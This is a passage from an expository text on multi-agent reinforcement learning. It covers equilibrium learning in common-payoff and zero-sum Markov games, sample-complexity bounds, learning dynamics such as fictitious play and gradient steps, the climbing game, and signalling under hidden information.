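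In the original two-state game with a shared reward, the procedure can converge to different values depending on where it starts. Both players taking their first action in A is an equilibrium that gives a reward of 3, and both taking their second is an equilibrium that gives a reward of 1. Suppose the procedure selects the first equilibrium if the current guess for $V(B)$ is at least 4, and the second otherwise. Starting from zero in both states, it converges to $V(A) = 2.67$ and $V(B) = 3.33$. Starting from 5 in both states, it converges to $V(A) = 5.33$ and $V(B) = 4.67$. The procedure is therefore not a contraction, since a contraction has only one fixed point.

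Reversing the rule is worse because the values never settle. When the players use the better equilibrium, $V(B)$ climbs towards 4.67, but once it reaches 4 the rule switches them to the other equilibrium. $V(B)$ then drops towards 3.33, and the rule switches them back. The proof of convergence fails because a tiny change in $V(B)$ around 4 moves $V(A)$ by 2. The plain maximum, which in effect selects the best equilibrium of every table, cannot produce such a jump.

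Donmez and colleagues study a learning method with no central planner to take that maximum, in which the players don't even see each other's actions. To prove convergence, they replace contraction with a property they call *quasi-monotonicity*. Each player keeps adjusting towards actions that earn more, and because the reward is shared, any improvement benefits both players. Their simultaneous changes and estimation errors can push the values down, but only by amounts that shrink to zero. Since the values are also bounded, they have to settle. However, they settle at an approximate equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't rule out the one that pays 1.

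### Learning values from play

Value iteration requires the rewards and transition probabilities. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values from experience instead. After a single player takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the *learning rate* $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities because each next state turns up in play with the right frequency. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate: the sum of the learning rates has to be infinite, and the sum of their squares finite.

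The extension to two players follows the two versions of value iteration. The learner observes both actions and keeps an entry for each joint action:

$$Q(s,a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

*Joint-action Q-learning*, used for common-payoff games, sets $V(s')$ to the largest entry in the table for $s'$. *Minimax-Q*, which Littman proposed in 1994 for zero-sum games, sets it to the minimax value of that table. Both methods converge to the right values under the conditions for Q-learning, with "every action" replaced by "every joint action". Neither player can meet this condition alone, because the other player may never try a certain action, which leaves a whole row or column of the table unexplored.

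In the football experiments, Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's action. Each method produced one policy by self-play and one by training against a random opponent. Training lasted a million steps, with the learning rate falling from 1 to 0.01 and 20% of actions chosen at random for exploration. Littman then tested each policy against a random player, a simple hand-built policy, and a "challenger" trained by Q-learning to beat that policy. The figures are percentages of completed games won.

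| Training | Against random | Against hand-built | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, self-play | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, self-play | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies performed almost equally well against the random player. Q-learning with self-play did by far the best against the hand-built policy, but Littman found that it had by luck learned a perfect defence against that particular opponent. Against the challenger, which tests exploitability, neither Q-learning policy won a game. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have won half their games if they had reached an equilibrium, so a million steps were not enough, even on a board of 20 squares.

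### Friends and foes

Joint-action Q-learning and minimax-Q differ only in how they compute $V(s')$. Hu and Wellman's *Nash-Q*, a method for general-sum games, uses the value of a Nash equilibrium of the table for $s'$. This is a problem when the table has several equilibria, and the method's convergence proof requires strict conditions on the tables that arise during learning.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided computing equilibria by having someone tell the learner in advance what kind of player it faces. With a friend, the learner assumes that both players will go for the cell that is best for the learner. With a foe, it assumes the worst. For player 1,

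$$V_1(s') = \begin{cases} \max_{a_1,a_2} Q_1(s',a_1,a_2) & \text{(friend)} \\[4pt] \max_p \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\,Q_1(s',a_1,a_2) & \text{(foe)} \end{cases}$$

Both updates are contractions, so the learner's estimates always converge if play covers every joint action, though not necessarily to equilibrium values. The friend values are equilibrium values if the game has an equilibrium that gives every player their highest possible payoff, as every common-payoff game does. The foe values are equilibrium values if the game has an equilibrium in which neither player can be hurt by a change in the other's policy, as every zero-sum game does.

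A learner that mislabels the other player as a friend or foe converges just as reliably. In the zero-sum version of the two-state game, a player 1 who expects a friend computes a value of 5.33 for state A and always picks the first row. Player 2 responds with the second column, which makes the state worth only 1.33 to player 1. In the common-payoff version, a player 1 who expects a foe picks the first row a quarter of the time and gets 2.33 from state A with any partner, even one who would have helped to earn 5.33.

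For some games neither label is right. The game between the couple who want to go to the cinema together but disagree about the film has no equilibrium of either kind. If each treats the other as a friend, each goes to their own favourite film, expecting the other to be there, and both end up alone with a payoff of 0.

### The cost of finding the best joint action

The convergence theorems for these methods do not specify how long learning takes. Suppose two players share the reward in a one-state game where each has 100 actions, and one of the 10,000 joint actions gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. The zeros give no hint of where to look next, so even if the players cooperate perfectly and never repeat a joint action, they will need about 5,000 trials on average to find the rewarded one. In general, a team whose players have $A$ and $B$ actions may need on the order of $A \times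 B$ trials.

A zero-sum game with the same table is easy. Player 2 wants to avoid the good cell, and can limit player 1 to 0.01 on average by choosing columns at random. Both players can therefore be close to an equilibrium without either of them finding the cell.

The difference arises partly because a team wants the best equilibrium, whereas all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. In the common-payoff game, as with the safe that needs two keys, most of the cells that pay 0 are equilibria too, so two players who would accept any equilibrium could stop searching almost at once. A team does the full $A \times B$ search to find the best one.

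### Published bounds

Researchers usually state such results for games that last a fixed number of steps $H$, with $S$ states, rewards between 0 and 1, and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$. These results concern how many complete games, or *episodes*, an algorithm must play in the worst case before its policies are within $\varepsilon$ of a solution.

In single-player problems, the best algorithms need about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Any MDP with $A \times B$ actions can be relabelled as a common-payoff game, so a team needs about $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find its best joint policy. An algorithm that controls both players during training can achieve this bound.

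The corresponding lower bound for zero-sum games is $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, because one player's choices might have no effect, which leaves the other with an ordinary MDP. Matching this bound has proved difficult, partly because of exploration. A single learner explores efficiently by acting on optimistic estimates, which make poorly explored actions look attractive. A team can do the same, since both players are optimistic about the same reward. In a zero-sum game, optimism means an upper estimate of each cell for player 1 and a lower one for player 2, so the game they solve at each state during learning is no longer zero-sum.

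Bai and Jin gave the first guarantees for self-play that did not assume easy access to every state. Their main algorithm, VI-ULCB, computes a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game at every state, a problem for which no efficient method is known. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) replaced the Nash equilibrium with a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over joint actions from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed action. A linear program can find one quickly.

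The same paper introduced Nash V-learning, for which the number of episodes needed grows with $A+B$ instead of $A \times B$. Each player scores only their own actions, based on how well those actions do against the opponent's play so far. The table below lists the number of episodes needed in the main zero-sum results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Source | Episodes |
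|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Bai and Jin | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash Q-learning | Bai and colleagues | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash V-learning | Bai and colleagues | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Nash-VI | Liu and colleagues | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound | | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ |

Nash-VI estimates the transition probabilities and runs an optimistic form of value iteration on them. Its sample complexity has the best possible dependence on $H$ and $S$ but still grows with the number of joint actions, $AB$. A later analysis of V-learning lowered its sample complexity bound to $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, so the better choice depends on $H$, $A$ and $B$. With 10 steps and 100 actions per player, $H^3AB$ is 10 million and $H^5(A+B)$ is 20 million, which favours Nash-VI. With 1,000 actions per player, they are 1 billion and 200 million, which favours V-learning.

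V-learning produces a nested mixture of many earlier policies, which is awkward to store and depends on the history of play. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) matches the bound of Nash-VI with a form of Q-learning that outputs a single policy depending only on the state and the step. The algorithm stores one value per state, joint action and step, whereas Nash-VI also stores an estimate of every transition probability. In a game the size of Littman's football, it stores 19,000 numbers per step instead of about 14 million.

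Both bounds hold only after a minimum number of samples, which Li and colleagues give as $SABH^{10}$ for their algorithm and $S^3ABH^4$ for Nash-VI. For football with 10-step episodes, each minimum is more than $10^{14}$, but Littman's learners did respectably after $10^6$. The guarantees cover the worst game of a given size, so they are more useful for judging how difficulty grows than for predicting how long a particular training run will take. Other results describe only how the amount of data needed depends on accuracy. *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) gives a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a variant of minimax-Q, so halving the permitted error quadruples the data.

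The zero-sum problem is essentially solved if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and try any joint action. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) compare two approaches in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The simpler one samples every combination of state and joint action equally often, estimates the game and solves the estimate, which takes about $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Each sample is a single step, which accounts for the extra factor of $H$. The other approach, Q-FTRL (*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, 2022), concentrates its samples on the actions that matter to each player and needs only about $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound with $\max(A,B)$ in place of $A+B$, a difference of at most a factor of two. Without a simulator, none of the algorithms above has both the $A+B$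 of V-learning and the $H^3$ of Nash-VI.

Learning an equilibrium can be easier than learning to beat one particular opponent. Bai and colleagues prove that if the opponent's policy can depend on the whole history of play, and not just on the current state, learning a best response is as hard as *learning parity with noise*, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. A learner looking for an equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to work out what a particular opponent is doing.

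## What happens when both players learn separately

Most of the methods so far rely on a learner that sees both players' actions, or on one program that controls both players during training. Two programs that learn separately each see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards, and each changes its policy to earn more. Each therefore faces an MDP that keeps changing as the other learns. In a common-payoff game, one program's improvement also raises the other's reward, but in a zero-sum game it lowers it. The other program then changes its policy in response, and the two can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

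### Potential and harmonic games

As in the first section, any pair of payoff tables $(A, B)$ splits into a common-payoff part and a zero-sum part. The common-payoff part pays $(A+B)/2$ to both players, and the zero-sum part pays $(A-B)/2$ to player 1 and $(B-A)/2$ to player 2. The split is unique because the difference between the common-payoff parts of any two splits would also be zero-sum, and a game that is both common-payoff and zero-sum pays 0 everywhere.

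However, the split into shared and opposed parts is a poor guide to how learners behave. Suppose two people each get 1 for their first action and −1 for their second, whatever the other does. Neither affects the other's payoff, yet the game has a non-zero opposed part. A learner compares its own actions while the other player's action stays fixed, so a bonus that depends only on the other player's action changes the shared and opposed parts without affecting what the learner learns.

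*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) therefore puts these bonuses into a separate "nonstrategic" part and splits the rest into a potential game and a harmonic game.

A *potential game* has a *potential function* $\phi$, a single quantity whose change equals each player's own gain whenever that player alone changes action. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, with the shared payoff as $\phi$. So is the game between the couple who disagree about which film to see. If player 1 picks the row and prefers film 1, a potential function is

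| | Film 1 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Film 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Film 2** | 0 | 2 |

If both are at film 1 and player 1 leaves, player 1 loses 2 and $\phi$ falls from 2 to 0. If player 2 leaves instead, player 2 loses 1 and $\phi$ falls from 2 to 1. Learners who respond only to their own gains will therefore behave as if both received $\phi$. The couple prefer different films, but this does not stop them from settling on one.

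In a *harmonic game*, the players' gains and losses from all the switches they could make alone add up to zero at each joint action. Matching pennies is an example, since in every cell one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Candogan and colleagues prove that every harmonic game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses all actions with equal probability, and that almost no harmonic game has an equilibrium without randomness.

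They also give a formula for two players with the same number of actions. First subtract from each payoff the player's average over their own actions, with the other player's action held fixed, which removes the nonstrategic part. Let $A$ and $B$ now be the adjusted tables, with $S = (A+B)/2$ and $D = (A-B)/2$. Then

$$\text{potential part} = (S+\Gamma,\; S-\Gamma), \qquad \text{harmonic part} = (D-\Gamma,\; -D+\Gamma),$$

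where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is half the difference between player 1's average payoff in row $i$ and player 2's average payoff in column $j$. The correction $\Gamma$ moves into the potential part whatever each player can gain regardless of what the other does. For the couple, $\Gamma$ equals $D$, so the harmonic part is zero. When each player has two actions, the harmonic part is always some multiple of matching pennies.

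The two ways of splitting a game can disagree completely. In the following zero-sum game, which Candogan and colleagues use as an example, the shared part is zero, but so is the harmonic part:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gains 1 by choosing the top row and player 2 gains 1 by choosing the left column, whatever the other does, so separate learners settle on those actions. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) prove in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* that if a two-player game differs only by nonstrategic bonuses from both a zero-sum game and a common-payoff game, each player almost always has one action that is best whatever the other player does. So opposed payoffs alone don't prevent learners from settling.

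### Climbing together and going round in circles

In matching pennies, let $x$ be player 1's probability of showing heads minus their probability of showing tails, and let $y$ be the same for player 2. Both lie between −1 and 1. Player 1's expected payoff is $xy$, and player 2's is $-xy$. If player 2 also received $xy$, the players would have the same preferences as the drivers in the side-of-the-road game.

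A *gradient* learner moves its policy a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. With a shared payoff of $xy$ and steps of size 0.1, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1x.$$

Both players are trying to increase the same payoff. Each step multiplies $x+y$ by 1.1 and $x-y$ by 0.9, so any tendency they share grows while their differences shrink. Unless $x+y$ starts at exactly zero, $x$ and $y$ both end at 1 or both end at −1, which are the two good equilibria.

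In the zero-sum version, only one sign changes:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1x.$$

The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, and the squared distance from it after one step is

$$(x+0.1y)^2 + (y-0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps while drifting outwards, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from it than when they started. Smaller steps reduce the drift but don't reverse it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 increase the distance by about 5%, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle at a constant distance.

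Other learning rules have the same problem. Under *exponential weights*, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of the total payoff it would have earned so far. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, report that this rule converges in potential games but diverges in zero-sum games like matching pennies, where the equilibrium mixes all the actions. If the players update continuously instead of in steps, they repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting point. Legacci and colleagues prove the same for every harmonic game.

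Players whose policies circle can still earn good payoffs. With continuous updates, a player who uses exponential weights never trails the total payoff of their best fixed action by more than the logarithm of the number of actions, however long the game lasts. But the player's policy at any given moment can be easy to exploit.

### Remedies for circling

Suppose that player 1 starts by showing heads 75% of the time and player 2 starts at 50%. After 100 gradient steps of size 0.1, player 1's final policy, called the *last iterate*, is far from equilibrium. It shows heads only 15% of the time, and an opponent who knew this could win 0.70 per round on average. The average of player 1's policies over the 100 steps, called the *average iterate*, is close to equilibrium. It shows heads 48% of the time and would lose only 0.04 per round to an opponent who knew it.

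The average of $x$ is close to zero because each step changes $y$ by $-0.1x$. The sum of all the values of $x$ is therefore ten times the total fall in $y$. Since $y$ can't fall by more than 2, that sum stays small however many steps it covers, and the average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

Averaging is the oldest remedy, and many guarantees for zero-sum learning apply only to the average iterate, so a program has to compute and store that average. This is easy for a table of probabilities in one state and harder for anything more complicated. In a common-payoff game, averaging is usually unnecessary and can do harm. For example, in the side-of-the-road game, the average of "always left" and "always right" is a coin toss, which is the worst equilibrium.

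*Extra-gradient* steps improve the last iterate directly. Each player takes a trial step, works out the gradient at the point where the two trial steps lead, and then applies that gradient from the original position. In matching pennies this gives

$$x \leftarrow 0.99x + 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow 0.99y - 0.1x,$$

which multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{0.9901}$. After 100 steps it has shrunk by 39% instead of growing by 64%. A plain step follows the tangent of the circle and so leaves it on the outside, whereas the gradient from the trial point already points slightly inwards.

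*Optimistic* gradient steps achieve much the same with one gradient calculation per step. They move along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. These methods need good information about payoffs. Legacci and colleagues note that optimistic exponential weights converges quickly in zero-sum games if the players observe their payoffs perfectly, but diverges if they don't. A separate learner normally sees only the reward for the action it took.

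*Regularisation* adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy, often the uniform one. With penalties of $0.05x^2$ for player 1 and $0.05y^2$ for player 2, the updates in matching pennies become identical to the extra-gradient updates above. This works well because the uniform policy is the equilibrium. In other games, the penalty moves the equilibrium. State A's zero-sum table from the previous section has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Player 1 should choose the first row a quarter of the time, which guarantees 0.75. If each player's penalty is half the squared difference between one half and the probability of their first action, player 1's equilibrium probability rises to 0.32 and the guarantee falls to 0.68. A weaker penalty distorts the game less but damps the circling more slowly. The section on competitive self-play covers regularisation in large games.

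### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, a gradient-free learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that they also converge to equilibrium in potential games, which include all common-payoff games.

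The reasons differ between the two classes and are easiest to see if the action frequencies change smoothly. Let $p$ and $q$ be the action frequencies of players 1 and 2, and let $A$ be player 1's payoff table. Row $i^*$ and column $j^*$ are the players' current best responses. Then $p$ moves towards $i^*$ and $q$ moves towards $j^*$.

In a zero-sum game, the total exploitability of the frequencies is

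$$E = \max_i\,(Aq)_i - \min_j\,(p^\top A)_j.$$

As $q$ moves towards $j^*$, the first term changes at the rate $A_{i^*j^*} - \max_i (Aq)_i$. As $p$ moves towards $i^*$, the second changes at the rate $A_{i^*j^*} - \min_j (p^\top A)_j$. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels $A_{i^*j^*}$, so $E$ changes at the rate $-E$ and decays to zero.

In a common-payoff game, the shared payoff $p^\top A q$ changes at a rate equal to the sum of what each player would gain from a best response. Neither gain can be negative, so the payoff never falls. It also can't rise without limit, so the gains must shrink to zero, which means the frequencies approach equilibrium.

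Even when the frequencies of a player's moves converge, the moves themselves can be predictable. In matching pennies, fictitious play produces longer and longer runs of the same move, so an opponent who knew the rule could predict nearly all of them.

Learning separately can fail for a team too. Suppose driver 1 begins as if the other had already gone left once and right 1.5 times, and driver 2 begins with those two numbers swapped. Driver 1 goes right and driver 2 goes left, so they crash. Each adds the other's action to the count. This changes both best responses, so in the next round driver 1 goes left and driver 2 goes right, and they crash again. They keep alternating like this forever. Each driver's frequencies approach half left and half right. Randomising independently with those probabilities would be an equilibrium and earn them 0.5 on average, but they crash every round and earn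 0.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play doesn't always converge, using a general-sum game with three actions per player. Every two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game, so convergence in each class can't carry over to all their mixtures. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which convergence does carry over. Suppose a game can be turned into a zero-sum or common-payoff game by positively rescaling each player's payoffs and adding bonuses that don't depend on that player's own action, changes that preserve best responses. Then fictitious play converges on every mixture $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)H$ of the game's potential part $P$ and harmonic part $H$. A program can check this condition quickly.

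### The climbing game

A team of separate learners may reach an equilibrium quickly and still do badly. The standard example is the *climbing game* from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, which studies separate Q-learners with a shared reward. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

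| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, but the cells worth −30 make it risky to aim for. Suppose player 1 knows nothing about player 2 and treats all three columns as equally likely. The first row then earns −6.33 on average, the second −5.67 and the third 1.67, so player 1 chooses the third. Now let the players take turns to play a best response:

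1. Player 2 responds to the third row with the third column, and both get 5.
2. Player 1 responds to the third column with the second row, and both get 6.
3. Player 2 responds to the second row with the second column, and both get 7.

The players stop there because if either one alone tried the first action, both would get −30. Only a simultaneous switch could take them from 7 to 11. Each step improved the shared reward, as it must in a potential game, but the players still ended up at the lower of two local maxima.

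Learners who start this way do even worse in Garrido-Merchán's game, where matching actions are worth 10, 6 or 4. Player 1 starts with the safe action, which is worth 4 when matched. Player 2's best response is to match it, and both players keep choosing it.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because a partner's exploration also lowers a learner's payoffs. Suppose player 2 chooses the first column with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. The first row is player 1's best choice only if $q$ is above 0.73. Two players who have already found the 11 would therefore abandon it if player 2 explored the second column too often.

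### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

A low reward in the climbing game usually means the partner chose the wrong action, not the learner. This suggests that a learner should discount bad results. Claus and Boutilier proposed exploration strategies that favour actions with good potential outcomes, and found that these strategies made players more likely to reach the best equilibrium. Later researchers built the same idea into how a learner estimates the value of its actions.

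- An *optimistic* learner rates each action by the highest reward it has ever produced.
- A *hysteretic* learner uses a large learning rate if a reward is better than expected and a small one if it is worse.
- A *lenient* learner ignores most low rewards at first and takes more of them into account as training goes on. One way to do this is to try an action several times and learn only from the best result.

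The table below shows the value player 1 would assign to each row of the climbing game if player 2 chose columns uniformly at random. The hysteretic learner learns ten times more slowly from rewards below its current estimate than from rewards above it, and the lenient learner uses the highest reward from five tries. The table's last column is for a modified game in which the cell worth 7 gives a reward of either 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7.

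| Learner | First | Second | Third | Second, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −5.67 |
| Hysteretic | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 | 6.13 |
| Lenient | 9.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| Optimistic | 11 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Without noise, all three forgiving learners prefer the first action. Player 2 does too, so both players choose it and get 11. If several joint actions tied for the best reward, the players would still need a way to agree on one.

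Noise makes these methods less reliable because they can't distinguish an unlucky reward from a partner's mistake. The optimistic learner never lowers its estimate after a lucky reward of 14, so it keeps choosing the second action and receives 7 on average. The lenient learner also prefers the second action at first. Its estimate of that action will fall as it ignores fewer low rewards, but by then its partner may have settled on the second action too. The hysteretic learner still ranks the actions correctly here, but noise reduces the gap between its estimates from 1.9 to 0.5. If the noisy cell gave rewards of 21 or −7 instead, this learner would rate the second action at 10.3 and choose it wrongly as well.

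A learner that responds more strongly to worse-than-expected rewards is less likely to be misled by noise, but more likely to abandon a good action because of its partner's mistakes. If the hysteretic learner's learning rate for worse-than-expected rewards were 0.3 times its rate for better-than-expected ones, it would prefer the third action even in the game without noise. The right ratio depends on how much of the variation in rewards comes from the partner and how much from chance, and a learner that sees only its own rewards doesn't have this information.

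### Games with many states

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend potential functions to games with many states. In a *Markov potential game*, each state $s$ has a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy such that

$$\Phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) - \Phi_s(\pi_1',\pi_2) = V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s) - V_1^{\pi_1',\pi_2}(s)$$

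for every change of policy by player 1, and likewise for player 2. All common-payoff Markov games qualify, with the shared value as $\Phi_s$.

A Markov game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in every state form a potential game. In one example, state 0 always gives player 1 a reward of 2 and player 2 nothing, and state 1 does the reverse. Actions don't affect the rewards, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But play stays in the same state if the players' actions match and moves to the other state if they differ. In state 0, player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to mismatch. The players are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium, which every Markov potential game must have.

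A Markov potential game can also contain a state that looks purely competitive. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, the players have opposed rewards in one state, but one step later each receives what the other has just earned, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both players therefore earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

They prove that separate gradient learners reach an approximate equilibrium of any Markov potential game. The proof has three steps:

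1. A change in a player's own policy has the same effect on $\Phi$ as on that player's value, so the separate learners together are doing gradient ascent on $\Phi$.
2. $\Phi$ is smooth, so gradient ascent with small enough steps keeps raising it until it is almost flat in every direction the players can move.
3. With the other player's policy fixed, each player faces an MDP, where a policy that no small change can improve is already optimal. A flat point of $\Phi$ is therefore an equilibrium.

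The learners need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to get within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium if they know their gradients exactly, and $1/\varepsilon^6$ if they estimate them from play. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of steps by 4 in the first case and by 64 in the second. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022) improved the $1/\varepsilon^6$ bound to the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, and their bound also covers some games with infinitely many states.

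Plain gradient learning can't offer the same guarantee in zero-sum games, since matching pennies is a zero-sum Markov game with one state. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for a method that works without the players knowing which kind of game they are in, and combined optimistic gradient steps with value estimates that change gradually. Other researchers had already shown that the last iterate of this method converges in zero-sum Markov games, and Ding and colleagues proved the same for two-player common-payoff games. They guarantee that in both kinds of game, the average distance from equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most of order $T^{-1/6}$, so halving this bound takes 64 times as many steps.

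*Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero Sum Stochastic Games* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022) does the same for fictitious play. In each state, the players build the table of immediate rewards and discounted future values that Shapley's operator uses. Each plays a best response in that table to the other player's past action frequencies, and gradually revises the values. In common-payoff games, the values can change as quickly as the frequencies. In zero-sum games, the error bound is proportional to how fast the values change, so the algorithm repeatedly halves that speed. Both versions require the players to know the transition probabilities and see each other's actions.

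In the method of Donmez and colleagues, each player quickly updates an estimate of how well each of its own actions is currently doing, moves its policy towards the best of them at a moderate pace, and slowly updates an estimate of the value of each state. The action estimates therefore have time to catch up before the policy has changed much. The players reach an approximate equilibrium in both zero-sum and common-payoff games, with an error proportional to how often they explore at random.

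These theorems do not determine which equilibrium the players reach in a common-payoff game. This matters because some equilibria can have higher payoffs than others, whereas all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. Leonardos and colleagues note that their learners may not reach the maximum of $\Phi$. In the climbing game, gradient learners that start from uniform policies and take small steps reach the equilibrium with payoff 7, although another equilibrium has payoff 11. Both satisfy the theorem. Wang and Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning guarantees that players reach the best equilibrium, but they must observe each other's actions.

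A designer who trains both players can restart training from many random pairs of policies and keep the pair with the highest score. With enough restarts, some pair will probably start close enough to the first row and first column to reach the payoff of 11. Learners that have different owners, or that learn while in use, can't restart together unless someone arranges it.

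## Hidden information: telling a partner, hiding from an opponent

In the games so far, both players have seen the whole state. In most card games, each player sees only some of the cards, and a robot in a team sees only what its own sensors detect. A player who acts on private information can reveal it to the other player, which helps the first player in a common-payoff game but hurts them in a zero-sum one.

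### Private observations

To model this, give each player $i$ a set of observations $O_i$. When the joint action $(a_1,a_2)$ leads to state $s'$, player 1 observes $o_1$ and player 2 observes $o_2$ with probability $Z(o_1,o_2 \mid s',a_1,a_2)$. Neither sees $s'$ itself. Player $i$'s *history* is everything that player has seen and done:

$$h_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, \dots, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t).$$

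A policy now gives the probability of each action after each history. The latest observation isn't enough, because a card a player saw three turns ago may still be in the opponent's hand.

Game theorists call this model a partially observable stochastic game. Its common-payoff case is the *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. With only one player, the model is a POMDP, and that player can replace the history with a *belief*, the probability of each state given the history. Two players can't do this because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, each also has to predict the other's actions, which depend on a history only the other has seen.

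A team whose members can't communicate can therefore do better by ignoring good private information. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers look for someone who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is accurate 80% of the time, and they can't talk. Both get 10 if they both enter the correct door, −10 if they both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. If each follows their own signal, they both choose correctly 64% of the time, both choose wrongly 4%, and split up 32%. With a penalty of 2, this earns 5.36 on average, close to the 6 they could earn by pooling their signals. With a penalty of 20, it earns −0.4, so they would do better to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, which earns 0.

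### A coin and one bit

Player 1 sees the result of a fair coin flip and sends Player 2 one bit, 0 or 1. Player 2 sees only the bit, then guesses heads or tails.

Let $x$ be player 1's probability of sending 1 after heads minus the probability of sending 1 after tails. Let $y$ be player 2's probability of guessing heads after a 1 minus the probability of guessing heads after a 0. Both lie between −1 and 1. The first measures how much the message depends on the coin, and the second how much the guess depends on the message. The probability of a correct guess is

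$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + xy).$$

The product $xy$ was also player 1's payoff in matching pennies in the previous section. Here too, the players want to change it in the same direction under common payoffs and in opposite directions under zero-sum payoffs.

Suppose both players get 1 for a correct guess. They can earn this every time with $x = y = 1$, where a 1 means heads, or with $x = y = -1$, where a 1 means tails. Either code is a convention, and the players must share it. If player 1 uses the first and player 2 the second, then $xy = -1$ and every guess is wrong, which is worse than having no message. Another equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*, is at $x = y = 0$. The message is unrelated to the coin, player 2 ignores it, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. Neither player can raise this payoff alone, because player 2 learns nothing from an uninformative message and an informative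 one doesn't help if player 2 ignores it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged, but to the wrong equilibrium.

Now suppose player 1 loses 1 whenever player 2 guesses correctly, and player 2 gains 1. If $x$ is anything other than 0, player 2 can choose a $y$ of the same sign and be right more than half the time. Lying doesn't help player 1, because reversing the truth is just using the other code, which player 2 can also decode. In equilibrium $x = 0$, so player 2 learns nothing from the message and is right half the time.

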